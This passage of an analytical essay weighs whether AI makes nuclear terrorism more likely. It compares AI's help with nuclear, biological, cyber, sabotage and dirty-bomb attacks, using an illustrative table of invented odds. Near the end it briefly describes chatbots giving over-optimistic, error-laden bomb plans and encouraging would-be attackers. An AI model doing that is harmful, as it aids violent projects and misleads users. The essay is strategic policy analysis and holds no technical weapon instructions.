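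This is good evidence that some extremists like the idea of nuclear terrorism, but it also supports Bajema and Zarka. Breivik wrote about nuclear attacks and then used a fertiliser bomb and guns. Atomwaffen talked about nuclear weapons, but the alleged plot was against a power plant. Roecker doesn't describe anyone in these groups trying to get fissile material or build a device, and he gives only one sentence to the possibility that AI could speed up learning how to build one.

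He also compares the dread that Hamas caused on 7 October 2023 with the effect a group might want from a nuclear weapon. Hamas used drones, rockets, bulldozers and paragliders, which suggests that a group can get much of that effect without a nuclear device.

Several of the groups that worry Roecker have state sponsors, and some have acted against their sponsors' interests. In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Nicolò Miotto suggests that AI could give groups an alternative to state sponsorship. AI may replace a sponsor's expertise, but a nuclear plot would need a sponsor mainly for material, which AI can't supply.

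### When another weapon becomes easier

Even if AI made a nuclear attack easier, it could make a group less likely to attempt one by helping more with another kind of attack. Miotto thinks language models are more likely to help terrorists with chemical and biological weapons than with nuclear ones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also singles out biological attack when it discusses catastrophic terrorism. It notes conflicting evidence, however. A RAND paper from December 2025 concluded that current models increase the biological risk, while an earlier experiment found no statistically significant improvement in planning. The two used different methods and measured different things.

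The table uses invented numbers to show how this substitution could work. The group from the earlier example, which has a 0.126 per cent chance of causing a nuclear explosion, now has two alternatives.

| Attack | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear device | 0.126% | 0.252% |
| Biological, chemical or cyber attack | 2% | 6% |
| Ordinary bombing | 60% | 70% |

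Suppose the group weighs each option by its chance of success and how much it would value succeeding. Without AI, it would choose the nuclear device over the biological, chemical or cyber attack only if it valued a nuclear explosion about 16 times as much as success with the alternative. With AI, it would have to value the explosion about 24 times as much, because AI doubles its chance of nuclear success but triples its chance with the alternative.

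AI does, however, make a nuclear device more attractive relative to an ordinary bombing. Without AI, the group would have to value a nuclear explosion about 476 times as much as a successful bombing to choose the device. With AI, it would have to value it about 278 times as much. AI could therefore make a group that now plants ordinary bombs more ambitious, but in this example the group would usually turn to a biological, chemical or cyber attack before a nuclear one.

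Aum Shinrikyo's history fits this pattern. The cult failed to find a workable source of uranium. According to Miotto, its attempted biological attacks also failed, largely because its lead biologist lacked the practical knowledge to produce a harmful strain. It then used nerve gas, which it could make. Better technical advice might have led the cult back to biology rather than uranium, since its biologists already had a laboratory and organisms to grow.

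But Aum, which worked on all three kinds of weapon within a few years, also shows that a rich group doesn't have to choose. If AI saves labour on one programme, such a group can put more people into another. And substitution only changes the type of attack. A city is little better off if terrorists release a pathogen there instead of setting off a nuclear device.

Less organised groups are more likely to stay with conventional weapons. Broekaert and Clarke write that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are now highly decentralised and inspire many attackers who act on their own, so tools that simplify planning are especially useful to them. A nuclear project needs central direction and patience, which such movements have largely given up. A 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological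 and nuclear ones. That makes sense judged by the number of attacks, but less sense judged by the number of deaths if one rare attack could kill a hundred thousand people.

### Predicting the first major attack

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Juelich and others. The study examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major terrorist attack that AI makes possible. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about such an attack, covering cyber, biological and chemical attacks but not nuclear ones.

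Casper came closest to explaining the omission of nuclear attacks in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* He said that AI companies and the British and American government institutes worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber risks, and he treated this as a guide to how a very harmful attack might happen. The choice of subjects therefore seems to follow the developers' priorities. Developers may have done less nuclear testing partly because good nuclear tests are hard to build, so the omission is only weak evidence that a nuclear attack is less likely.

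The first major attack is also unlikely to be nuclear because of how "major" is defined. Casper told Pazzanese that a major attack is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is similar to the thresholds in some AI laws. Many kinds of attack could reach that level long before anyone built a nuclear device.

But the first attack need not be the greatest danger. Suppose there is an even chance of a chemical attack that kills 100 people and a one in 1,000 chance of a nuclear explosion that kills 100,000. The chemical attack is 500 times as likely, but the nuclear explosion has twice the expected deaths (100 versus 50). A government deciding how to spend its money therefore has to consider nuclear weapons, even though a study of the first attack can reasonably leave them out.

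### Symbolism and false confidence

Some groups might want a nuclear explosion in particular. Terrorists use violence to send a message, and no other weapon has the same reputation. Glazzard and colleagues cite research suggesting that extremists consider whether a technology fits their movement's values as well as whether it works. Bin Laden's question to the Saudi cleric was about values. A nuclear explosion might fit the ideology of an accelerationist or an apocalyptic cult so well that they would not accept an easier weapon instead.

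In the table's terms, such a group might value a nuclear explosion a thousand times as much as any other attack. It would choose the nuclear device with or without AI, and AI would double its chance of success. So substitution offers the least protection against the people most committed to a nuclear attack. There seem to be very few such people, but their intent is hard to observe, as it was with Aum in Australia.

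AI might also persuade a group to attempt a device it can't build. Glazzard and colleagues use the term "false affordance" for a tool that seems to offer a benefit it doesn't have. A chatbot's plan for a bomb could be an example, since models can be too optimistic and a novice may not notice the errors. Some people are ready to believe in a shortcut even without AI, as the buyers of red mercury show.

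An accurate model could have the opposite effect and persuade a group like Aum to give up before buying any land. Models have become more reliable, so they may come to discourage such groups more often than they give them false hope. But a person who wants encouragement can keep asking until he gets it, and nobody has published a test of whether talking to AI makes such projects look more or less feasible to the people considering them.

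More attempts would raise the total risk even if most had no real chance of succeeding. They could also do harm without producing a nuclear explosion. Thieves might kill guards, or steal material they can't use and sell it to someone who can. A workshop accident could irradiate people nearby. Even unsuccessful buyers could encourage thefts by convincing people with access to nuclear material that they could sell it.

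On the other hand, a group that wastes two years and most of its money on a bomb it can't build has less time and money left for attacks that would work. It may also get caught in a police sting. The extra attempts are most worrying when a mistaken group is good enough at theft to get the material, even if it could never have made a device.

### Sabotage and dirty bombs

A group attracted to nuclear terrorism could sabotage a nuclear plant or use a dirty bomb, neither of which requires fissile material. Both are probably more likely than an improvised nuclear device. AI seems to help more with sabotage than with a dirty bomb.

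Saboteurs don't have to take anything out of the site, hide stolen material or build a complicated device. Their plot can be smaller and shorter than a bomb project, so it has a better chance of staying secret. They can also use AI for the tasks at which it has improved most, such as hacking. CSIS calls the use of AI-assisted drones against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear sites an immediate risk, because many terrorist groups already fly drones and the war in Ukraine has sped up the use of AI in drones.

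Roecker cites a 2019 attack on a Saudi oil facility, which used at least 20 drones and several cruise missiles and stopped half the country's oil production. He attributes it to the Houthis, although the United States blamed Iran. Either way, the attackers used weapons that few groups could get without a state's help. An oil facility is also easier to damage than a reactor behind thick concrete. Damage to a nuclear plant doesn't necessarily release radiation, as the sabotage at Doel showed.

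The main obstacle to a dirty bomb is getting a radioactive source. The device itself is fairly simple, so better instructions would add little. Miotto counts the difficulty of getting radiological material among his reasons for expecting language models to help more with chemical and biological weapons. In 1995 Basayev showed that a group could get a source and place it in a capital city, yet no terrorist group is publicly known to have set off a dirty bomb in the three decades since. Many groups have had the skill to make one, so a lack of interest probably explains part of why none has, and AI doesn't obviously make groups more interested.

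Either kind of attack could meet the Belfer study's definition of a major event without killing anyone, if it did more than $1 billion in damage. Repairs at Doel cost about a tenth of that. If hackers used AI to do ten times as much damage to a nuclear plant as was done at Doel, most of the public would see the first major AI-enabled attack as a nuclear one, but it would count as a cyberattack in the study's terms.
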